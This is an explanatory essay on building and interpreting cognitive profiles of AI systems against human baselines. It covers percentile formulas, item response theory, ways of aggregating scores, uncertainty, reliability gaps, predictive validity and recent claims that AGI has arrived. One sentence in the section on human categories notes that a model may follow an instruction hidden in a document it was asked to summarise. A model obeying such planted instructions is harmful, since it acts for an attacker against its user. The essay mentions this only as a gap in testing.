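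The proposal doesn't specify which country the human participants should come from. This probably matters little for a test of tracking moving dots, but a great deal for a question about whether to insist on paying a taxi driver, because customs differ between countries.

Volunteers rarely match the population, so testers usually have to weight the results. Suppose 70% of the participants are under 40, compared with 40% of the population, and a system outperforms 50% of the younger participants and 80% of the older ones. It outperforms 59% of the sample (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80), but weighting by age gives an estimate of 68% for the population (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80).

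Giving every participant every task would also take too long. With five tasks per faculty and 20 minutes per task, each person would need about 17 hours. Few people would agree to that, and those who did might not be typical. A more practical plan is to give each person some of the tasks and use statistics to put the results on one scale.

### Who took the test, and how

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting how AI models do on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It lists details of the human baseline that a developer should publish: how many people took part, their qualifications and scores, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another reference point, such as expert judgement.

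*ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people tried the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not how well an ordinary adult would do.

ARC-AGI-2 has a broader baseline. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the final set contains only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles follows from this selection rule. A puzzle could stay in the set even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed. Comparing one system's score with that 100% therefore compares an individual with a group. It would be fairer to compare the system's score with the average person's, or to compare the group's 100% with the share of puzzles that at least two of several AI systems can solve.

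Selection can also affect an efficiency baseline. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the people in the ARC-AGI-3 comparison as "human solvers". Someone who gives up on a level has no action count to compare with the system's, so this measure can make people look more efficient than they are.

Online participants may also secretly use AI. Suppose a system outperforms 90% of people who work without help, but 200 of the 1,000 participants paste the questions into a chatbot and score higher than the system. The system then outperforms 90% of the other 800, which is only 72% of all participants. On questions that chatbots get wrong, cheating would instead make the system look better.

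Supervising participants in person is the safest remedy, but it costs more and makes a representative sample harder to recruit. Online, testers can block copying and record how long each answer takes. They can also include a few questions that people find easy and chatbots get wrong, although they would have to replace these as chatbots improve. These precautions are unnecessary if the tested system can use a chatbot, because the participants should then have one too.

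### Turning a score into a percentile

Burnell and colleagues would place a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms. They don't say how to treat people who get the same score as the system. A common solution is to count half of them:

percentile = 100 × (people who scored lower + ½ × people who tied) ÷ all the people

Suppose 1,000 adults and a system take two tests with 20 questions each. The easy one is about reading clocks, and the hard one is about finding the rule behind a series of numbers.

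| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| The system's score | 19 (95%) | 8 (40%) |
| People who scored lower | 30 | 960 |
| People who tied | 40 | 20 |
| People who scored higher | 930 | 20 |
| The system's percentile | 5 | 97 |

The system answers nearly every clock question correctly, but almost everyone scores higher. It still outscores almost everyone on the number questions, even though it gets most of them wrong. A chart of the raw scores would therefore suggest that it is weak on the number questions, when its weakness compared with people is on the clock questions.

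Ties matter a lot on easy tests. If the system read the last clock correctly, it would tie with 930 people and outperform 70, which puts it at about the 54th percentile. A tester who counted only the people it outperformed would put it at the 7th percentile and report a serious weakness in a system with a perfect score. Even with the better formula, one question moves the system by almost 50 percentile points, so easy tests need many questions.

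Calculating a system's percentile requires the full distribution of people's scores, because an average doesn't show how many people the system outperformed. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news article, covers a test of 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has unspoken authority. The human control group scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. These figures don't show whether Astra did worse than every participant or better than a few of them. The article describes Astra's score as slightly better than guessing, which would be true if every question had two possible answers. But in that case the median model, at 30.9%, would have done far worse than guessing.

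The number of participants limits how precise a percentile can be. For a system near the median, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 people and about 10 with 100. Small samples are even less useful at the top of the scale, because with 100 people, one person makes the difference between the 98th percentile and the 99th.

### Item response theory

A simple total treats every question alike, although some are harder than others and some are better at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory could give more robust results. It estimates the properties of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is:

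*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If *θ* equals *b*, that chance is 50%. With *a* = 2, it is 88% for someone whose ability is one unit above *b* and 12% for someone one unit below. With *a* = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of who is more able.

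With this theory, testers can compare people who answered different questions. Suppose two people each get 70% right, one on questions with *b* = −1 and the other on questions with *b* = 1, all with *a* = 1. The formula gives them abilities of about −0.15 and 1.85. If ability in the population follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, these are the 44th and 97th percentiles. Testers could therefore divide 17 hours of tasks among many people, as long as the sets given to different people had some questions in common.

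Estimating *a* and *b* takes a lot of data. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table of which models got which questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge. It covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the cells have a result, so each question has about seven answers on average. That is far too few to estimate two parameters reliably. A sample of 1,000 people who each answered a tenth of the questions would provide 100 answers per question.

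Some questions can also be relatively harder for machines than for people. Suppose difficulty is estimated from people's answers, and a system gets 90% of the hard questions right (*b* = 2) but only 50% of the easy ones (*b* = −2), again with *a* = 1. Its score on the hard questions implies an ability of about 4.2, and anyone with that ability should get 99.8% of the easy questions right. Its score on the easy questions implies an ability of −2. No single value fits both results, and an average would describe the system badly.

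Psychologists call this differential item functioning when it happens between groups of people of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question about cricket may be harder for people who have never seen the game. An AI system may do well on hard questions because they resemble material from its training data. It may fail easy ones because they involve counting letters in words that it receives as single tokens, or reading a drawing that a person understands at a glance.

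In human testing, test developers usually review such questions and often remove them. Removing them could be a mistake here, because the questions that people find easy and machines find hard may reveal the weaknesses a tester is looking for. The tester should instead check whether the difficulty comes from the ability under test. If a system fails a reasoning question because it misread the diagram, the tester should describe the diagram in words, and keep the question if the system still fails. When no single ability value fits the system's results, the tester can report results on the easy and hard questions separately.

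### Three hypothetical profiles

A tester can draw the profile from the system's percentile on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical systems. The first is below the human median on at least one faculty, and they expect it to struggle in at least some real-world contexts. The second is above the median on all ten, and they expect it to do well in many contexts. The third is at the 99th percentile on all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

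They write that a system above the median on every faculty can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it outperforms may differ from one faculty to the next. If the correlations between faculties are 0.5, only about 9% of people are below the median on all ten, and the same share are above it on all ten. A system exactly at every median would therefore outperform only about 9% of people on every faculty.

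The same applies at the top. In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten would beat the third system on each faculty. If a different ten people beat it on each faculty, about 100 people, a tenth of the sample, would beat it on at least one.

Burnell and colleagues also mention a stricter standard, matching or beating the best person in the sample on every faculty. They note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, yet in their chart caption they describe the third system as exceeding the sample maximum. This standard would depend heavily on the number of participants. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 people typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

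### Combining ten percentiles

A profile has ten numbers, but people who want to rank systems or track progress often prefer a single number. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile in reasoning, 90th in generation, 85th in problem solving, 80th in memory, 70th in social cognition, 60th in perception, 50th in executive functions, 40th in metacognition, 30th in learning and 20th in attention. The arithmetic mean of these percentiles is 62.

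That mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. The generalised mean has an exponent, *p*, that controls how far this can happen. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) ÷ *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest score. Here are the results for the invented system and for two versions of it that each score 18 points lower on one faculty.

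| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile | 62 | 56 | 49 | 20 |
| Reasoning falls from 95 to 77 | 60 | 55 | 48 | 20 |
| Attention falls from 20 to 2 | 60 | 44 | 15 | 2 |

The arithmetic mean falls by the same amount for both losses. The harmonic mean hardly changes when reasoning gets worse, but it falls by more than two-thirds when attention nearly disappears. The minimum doesn't change when reasoning gets worse, and it wouldn't change if the nine faculties above the lowest improved.

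The right exponent depends on how the system will be used. If it can hand over any task that needs good attention, the arithmetic mean may be reasonable. If every task needs all ten faculties, something closer to the minimum is better.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati avoids choosing an exponent by averaging the generalised mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This average corresponds to the area under the curve of *M*<sub>*p*</sub>. The invented system would score about 56. When Fourati applied the method to the ten components of the CHC-based AGI Score, GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% (the figure published at the time) to 24%.

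GPT-5's new score of 24% is so low mainly because it got zero for long-term memory storage. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 0.0001%. With a floor of 1% and the component scores that Hendrycks and colleagues now publish, the same method gives about 36%. A memory test can hardly distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%, so the 24% is partly a result of which floor was chosen.

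The measure also reacts strongly to small improvements in a system's lowest scores. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor whose memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% while everything else stays the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, but its score on Fourati's measure would more than double, to about 54%. That might be right if memory holds back everything else, but the formula assumes this, and establishing it would take evidence about how the system performs.

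As support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale. An easier set of puzzles would have given higher results without any change in the model.

Averaging percentiles also has a problem, because they are not evenly spaced. On a normal curve, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1. Averaging percentiles treats these gains as equal. Testers could instead average standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations a system is above or below the human mean. But standard scores have no upper limit. A system that is 1 standard deviation below the mean on nine faculties and 20 above it on the tenth averages 1.1 above, even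 though about 84% of people outperform it on each of those nine.

Publishing the profile as separate scores avoids all these choices and shows where the system is weak, which a single number would hide. Anyone who wants a single number can calculate one from those scores.

### How uncertain the profile is

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a system's scores, each of which needs a different remedy: the quality and variety of the tasks, construct validity, and random variation in the system's answers.

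Suppose a system takes five attention tasks and scores at the 70th, 55th, 62nd, 20th and 58th percentiles. The mean is 53, just above the human median. If these five are a random sample of the attention tasks a tester might have used, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 77, so the system's attention could well be below the median. Running each task 100 times would make each percentile more precise but leave the five just as far apart. With 20 tasks that varied to the same extent, the interval would shrink to about 9 points either side of the mean. The 20th percentile score is also worth checking, because that task may measure something the others don't.

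More tasks don't help if they all share a flaw. If all 20 tasks used very long texts, a system that handles long texts badly would get consistently low percentiles. The interval would be narrow, but the score would partly measure how well the system handles long texts instead of the ability the tasks were meant to test.

A test can also be valid for people but not for machines. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) uses the bar exam as an example. The understanding people need to pass it carries over to legal work. A language model that passes has produced answers that look correct, which doesn't show that it can advise a nervous client. The article calls the use of human ability tests for AI "fundamentally misleading", which seems too strong, because testers can check whether systems with higher scores do better at other tasks that need the same ability. A percentile can't replace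 that check. Scoring better than 90% of adults on an attention test suggests good attention in a person because psychologists have studied what such tests predict in people.

Random variation is the easiest to reduce, by repeating the test and adding questions. It is also the one leaderboards are most likely to report. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) ranks models by their 95% confidence intervals. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with similar scores often share a rank.

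This rule is cautious. Suppose one model scores 50% and another 55%, each with a margin of 3 points. The intervals overlap between 52% and 53%, so neither model counts as better. But if the errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points, which excludes zero. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually narrow the interval further.

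### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average over repeated attempts can hide whether a system is reliable. Two systems might each get 90% of their answers right, one by always solving the same nine questions out of ten and the other by failing each question at random about one time in ten. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measure this difference on questions that most people find easy. They tested 18 models from leading companies on a benchmark of 544 prompts covering 20 basic capabilities.

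They report three kinds of score. Pass@1 is the chance of a right answer on one attempt. Pass@4 is the chance of at least one right answer in four attempts, and pass<sup>4</sup> is the chance that all four are right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 possible sets of four attempts. Every set includes a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%, but only five sets contain no mistake, so pass<sup>4</sup> is 5/15, or 33%.

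The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the strictest measure, family pass<sup>4</sup>, a model passes a family only if all 16 of its answers, four per prompt, are correct.

The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, and all five solved every family at least once. Their family pass<sup>4</sup> averaged 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass<sup>4</sup> of 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a family pass<sup>4</sup> of 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest model had 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues use the term "Family Reliability Gap" for the difference between the share of families a model solves at least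 once and the share it solves every time. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Astra's two scores also show that its mistakes are concentrated in a few families. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, so all of its mistakes are in the other 7.6%, where it got an average of between four and five of the 16 answers wrong.

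Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. One public question, for example, shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include images, so some of this concentration reflects the choice of questions, and a version with more text would have produced a different score.

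The benchmark is also too small to give a profile by capability. Causal and counterfactual reasoning has only two families, and general arithmetic has three. If a model fails one family in each, its scores are 50% and 67%. To calculate confidence intervals for the overall score, Kelly and colleagues draw 136 families at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 10,000 times. They draw whole families because a model that fails one prompt is likely to fail its variations too, so the 544 prompts provide less information than 544 unrelated prompts would.

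They tested the models without external tools or harnesses so that the results would describe the models themselves. Burnell and colleagues recommend the opposite for cognitive profiles, although Burnell is an author of both papers. A model that could run code to crop and enlarge the neon sign might do better.

The way the benchmark's questions were chosen complicates any claim about progress. A question qualified only if, in May or June 2026, at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the benchmark over six months. Some improvement would be likely even if the models hadn't gotten better. A model that normally gets a question right 90% of the time has about a 34% chance of getting it wrong at least once in four attempts. If the question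 enters the benchmark because of that error, the same model will probably do better on it next time.

The selection also affects the comparison with people. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, which guaranteed them an average of at least 75%, and they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, although its figure also covers the variations. The best models may therefore already do better than the average person on single attempts, even on questions chosen because models fail them.

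A single attempt can't show whether people are more reliable. If a person's mistakes were independent, a success rate of 90.8% would give 16 right answers in a row only about 21% of the time. But someone who miscounts the mugs in a picture because they were in a hurry may get every similar question right when they slow down. A fair comparison would have people answer all four variations several times, with days between sessions so they couldn't repeat remembered answers.

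## What a cognitive profile can and cannot show

A profile might put a system at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in attention, but an insurer that wants the system to check claims needs to know which claims it will get wrong. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a test predicts performance on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack evidence of predictive validity for their ten faculties, but other researchers have tested it for profiles based on different lists of faculties.

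### Matching abilities to demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

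The researchers took 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question on every scale, using written descriptions and three examples per level. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on average.

It is safer to treat the levels as an order of difficulty than as a comparison with people, although they are defined in terms of human performance. Roughly, if 10<sup>*l*</sup> people try a question at level *l*, there should be a 95% chance that at least one of them gets it right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a false-belief story like the one about Nadia's key may be at level 4, which would require a group of 10,000, yet many six-year-olds can answer such questions.

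The researchers estimate a model's ability on one scale using only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B's ability on the scale for knowledge of natural science was 4.3, and it got 62% of the questions used for that estimate right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

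### How good are the predictions?

For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right. The table gives the AUC of these predictions, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What the program used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
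|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only the ability and knowledge ratings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings clearly help, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. But a high AUC doesn't by itself show that separate abilities matter. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. Someone who knew which questions were easy, but not which abilities they required, could predict the model's successes with an AUC of 0.81. A more demanding test would be to take two models with the same overall score, one weak at attention and the other at arithmetic, and predict which fails each question.

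The programs in the table also learned from the ratings and each model's past answers, without using its ability profile. Zhou and colleagues tested the profile separately. For each scale, they subtracted the demand from the model's ability, converted the difference into a probability of success, and combined the probabilities with a generalised mean. The best exponent they tried, 0.25, gave an AUC of 0.76, barely above the 0.74 for atypicality, volume and guessing alone. However, the program that used those three ratings had the advantage of training on the model's results.

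One possible reason is that averaging lets strong abilities offset one that is too weak for the task. In the paper's illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, and should fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Its probabilities of meeting the four demands are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their generalised mean, leaving out guessing, is 57%, so the formula makes success more likely than failure.

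Predictions were also worse for models that reason at length, as most leading systems now do. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions on new tasks and benchmarks mainly to their questions covering too few combinations of demands. They also had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

*Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 version, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUC on new questions from familiar tasks, and its AUC on new tasks is 0.85. AUC differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate but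 had an AUC of only 0.5.

### From test questions to real work

Later studies have extended this kind of prediction. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated fine-grained abilities for 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks and used them to predict how the models would do on held-out questions, with average AUCs between 0.80 and 0.89. Predictions from a single overall ability had an AUC of only 0.50, because the method assigned the same difficulty to every new question and a model's single ability therefore gave the same prediction for all of them. The comparison is thus weaker evidence for fine-grained abilities than the gap in AUC suggests.

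Coding agents are closer to real work. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) predicts whether an agent will complete a programming task from features of the task, the underlying model and the harness. Separating the model from the harness makes it possible to estimate how much a harness contributes regardless of which model it runs. However, some of the task features can come from the task's tests and finished solution, which a customer with a new job wouldn't have.

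A model can also do well on one task and badly on another that seems closely related. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset. For example, a model that predicts people's incomes well from a survey might be bad at predicting whether they rent their homes. Expertise in the subject didn't explain the differences. A profile's score for "reasoning" may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular reasoning task, since that label covers far more varied tasks than one survey does.

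Stanford AIMS is running an independent comparison of prediction methods, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepts entries from September to November 2026. Teams write code that predicts whether a system answered a question correctly, and the same model in two harnesses counts as two systems. The organizers run the code on results they have never released and calculate a Brier score for each system. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

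All of this concerns tasks that someone has already turned into a test. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to connect profiles with jobs. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on eight dimensions, using 19,535 benchmark questions. They also surveyed 410 employees. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it needed most.

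A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by each ability's share of the activity. For example, a system with a planning ability of 2 and a language ability of 8 would score about 6.1 for a job that was 80% language and 20% planning. If the weights were reversed, it would score about 2.6.

The six models had similar profiles. They were strong in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and mostly weak in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. The social cognition scores may be too high, because several of the benchmarks used are theory-of-mind tests, on which models often do better than their behaviour suggests.

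Attention is missing from these profiles. The researchers had two language models rate how much of each ability every question required. The models' ratings barely agreed on the single scale for attention and inhibitory control, so the researchers dropped it. They also merged the remaining 16 abilities into eight dimensions, because questions that demanded one ability often demanded another.

To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated answers from 20 systems with known profiles, then tried to recover the profiles from those answers. The recovered strengths and weaknesses correlated with the true ones at 0.92. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so this result shows only that the method works if those assumptions are right. They leave testing on real tasks to future work and recommend using the suitability scores to choose what to pilot.

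The insurer could run such a test itself by using a system's profile to predict which of 500 old claims the system will misjudge, then checking whether those predictions beat an experienced claims manager's. Even a system that makes many mistakes can be useful if they are predictable. A system that misjudges every claim in a foreign currency is easier to use than one that makes half as many mistakes at random, because staff know which claims to check.

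### Do human tests and categories fit machines?

In 2025 Tom Sühr and colleagues argued that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for AI, because the evidence that human tests are valid comes from studies of people. For example, recalling a list of 20 words is a measure of memory because psychologists have checked that people who recall more words also tend to remember more in other situations. That evidence doesn't apply to an AI system, so calling its score a measure of memory needs new evidence.

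Each of these steps is hard to dispute. Prunty and colleagues add that human tests and hiring practices take many abilities for granted. An employer doesn't check whether an applicant can keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, because practically every adult can. The argument establishes that human tests need checking before anyone trusts them on machines, but not that they would fail the check. A test designed for AI would need the same kind of evidence.

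A more radical version of the objection is that the categories themselves are wrong for machines. Zhou and colleagues partly agree. They think "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful for AI systems, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" don't reveal much about them. The factor analyses of models' scores also give little reason to expect machines' abilities to group together as human abilities do.

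The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn about two mistakes in the other direction, which lead people to underestimate a model. One is to conclude from a failure that the model lacks an ability, when something incidental, such as confusing instructions, caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a success because the model achieved it differently from a person.

Burnell and colleagues can reply that their taxonomy specifies what a system accomplishes, not how. This is a good answer to the complaint that a machine's attention or memory isn't like ours. If a system reliably finds the right ferry berth among hundreds of similar notes, in every format testers can devise, it can do what people need selective attention for.

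The reply is weaker when someone uses the score to predict performance outside the test. Suppose two assistants each remember 95% of a user's 50 appointments. One looks them up in a calendar, and the other rereads the whole conversation every time. With 5,000 appointments, the first may do as well as before while the second fails completely. Only examining the mechanism, or testing with thousands of appointments, could have revealed this difference. The problem is smaller when testing people, because human memories work in broadly similar ways.

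Focusing on outcomes also doesn't settle which outcomes to test. A list based on human abilities may miss weaknesses that people don't have. For example, a model may follow an instruction hidden in a document that its user asked it to summarize.

Whether a profile needs human categories depends on what it is for. Testing whether a system has the full range of human abilities requires them somewhere, because the question is partly about people. But a profile meant to predict where a system will fail can use whatever predicts failure best, even if it isn't an ability. In Zhou and colleagues' data, that includes how unusual a question is.

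### Had AGI arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". Speaking for himself, he added, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, then said that "AGI has arrived."

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society replied that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and pointed out that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. ARC Prize cautioned that mastering ARC-AGI-3 was not proof of AGI. Gary Marcus responded to Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

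Within days of these claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify it. A cognitive profile has to describe one system, so finding the proof can't count towards Astra's profile.

These are the results closest to each of the main faculties that AGI Society lists. Matching results to faculties takes some judgement.

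| Faculty | Closest result for Astra | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | also requires planning and action |
| Generation | OSWorld 2.0 | no speech or physical movement |
| Attention | none | |
| Learning | ARC-AGI-3 | short games with fixed rules |
| Memory | 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | mostly facts, and Astra had tools |
| Reasoning | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | only advanced mathematics |
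| Metacognition | none | |
| Executive functions | ARC-AGI-3 | doesn't isolate planning |
| Problem solving | FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 | few everyday problems |
| Social cognition | none | |

Three of the five under-tested faculties had no direct evidence, and the evidence for several other faculties was narrow. ARC-AGI-3 includes a comparison with people, but they are not a representative sample of adults. Astra scored far below the human control group on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of images and videos. That result comes from outside the list and counts against the claims.

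Huang and Brockman may still have been right by their own definitions of AGI. If AGI means efficient learning, as ARC Prize defines it, Astra's game results are important evidence, though they cover a narrow range of skills. The public results were too incomplete to support the claim if AGI means the full range of human cognitive abilities, but the empty rows don't refute it either, because Astra may have abilities that nobody had tested.

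A full profile of a real system across DeepMind's ten faculties would help, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest substitutes are the AGI Score for GPT-5, Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales, and Prunty and colleagues' eight dimensions. None of them ranks a system against a representative sample of adults. Testers would also have to work quickly, since a company may replace the system before they finish recruiting participants.

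### Training toward the tests

Once a well-known organization publishes profiles, developers will try to improve their models' results. This is partly the aim, because a visible weakness in metacognition gives a company a reason to work on it. But a company can raise its model's score either by improving the ability or by training the model on tasks like those in the test.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent the second approach. If developers know that the attention test uses long logs full of similar names, they can generate a million such logs for training. Suppose this raises a system's accuracy on the test from 60% to 90%. The tester then gives both versions of the system several kinds of attention task that nobody has used before, and the old version scores 58% and the new one 64%. If the two sets of tasks are about equally hard, only a fifth of the 30-point gain has carried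 over. Some of that 6-point gain may come from general improvements to the model.

Training on similar tasks isn't necessarily cheating. If practice with logs also made the system better at finding the important clause in a contract or the one wrong dose in a list of prescriptions, its attention would have improved, and it would deserve the higher score. The tester needs to know how far the improvement extends, and Zhou and colleagues' atypicality scale could help, because a gain confined to familiar kinds of question would suggest narrow training.

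Testers can make narrow training less worthwhile by introducing new kinds of task every year. They would need to repeat some old tasks to keep scores comparable over time. They would also need to collect human baselines for the new tasks, which is expensive.

Companies can also choose what to publish. A developer that tests all ten faculties and reports the best six will appear to have a strong system. An independent publisher could prevent this by always listing all ten faculties and marking those without results "not tested".

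If the press mainly reports whether a system is above the human median on every faculty, a company gets much more credit for raising its system's attention score from the 45th percentile to the 55th than from the 5th to the 40th, even though the larger improvement could easily be more useful to customers. Reporting percentiles with their margins of error would give companies less reason to concentrate on faculties just below the median.
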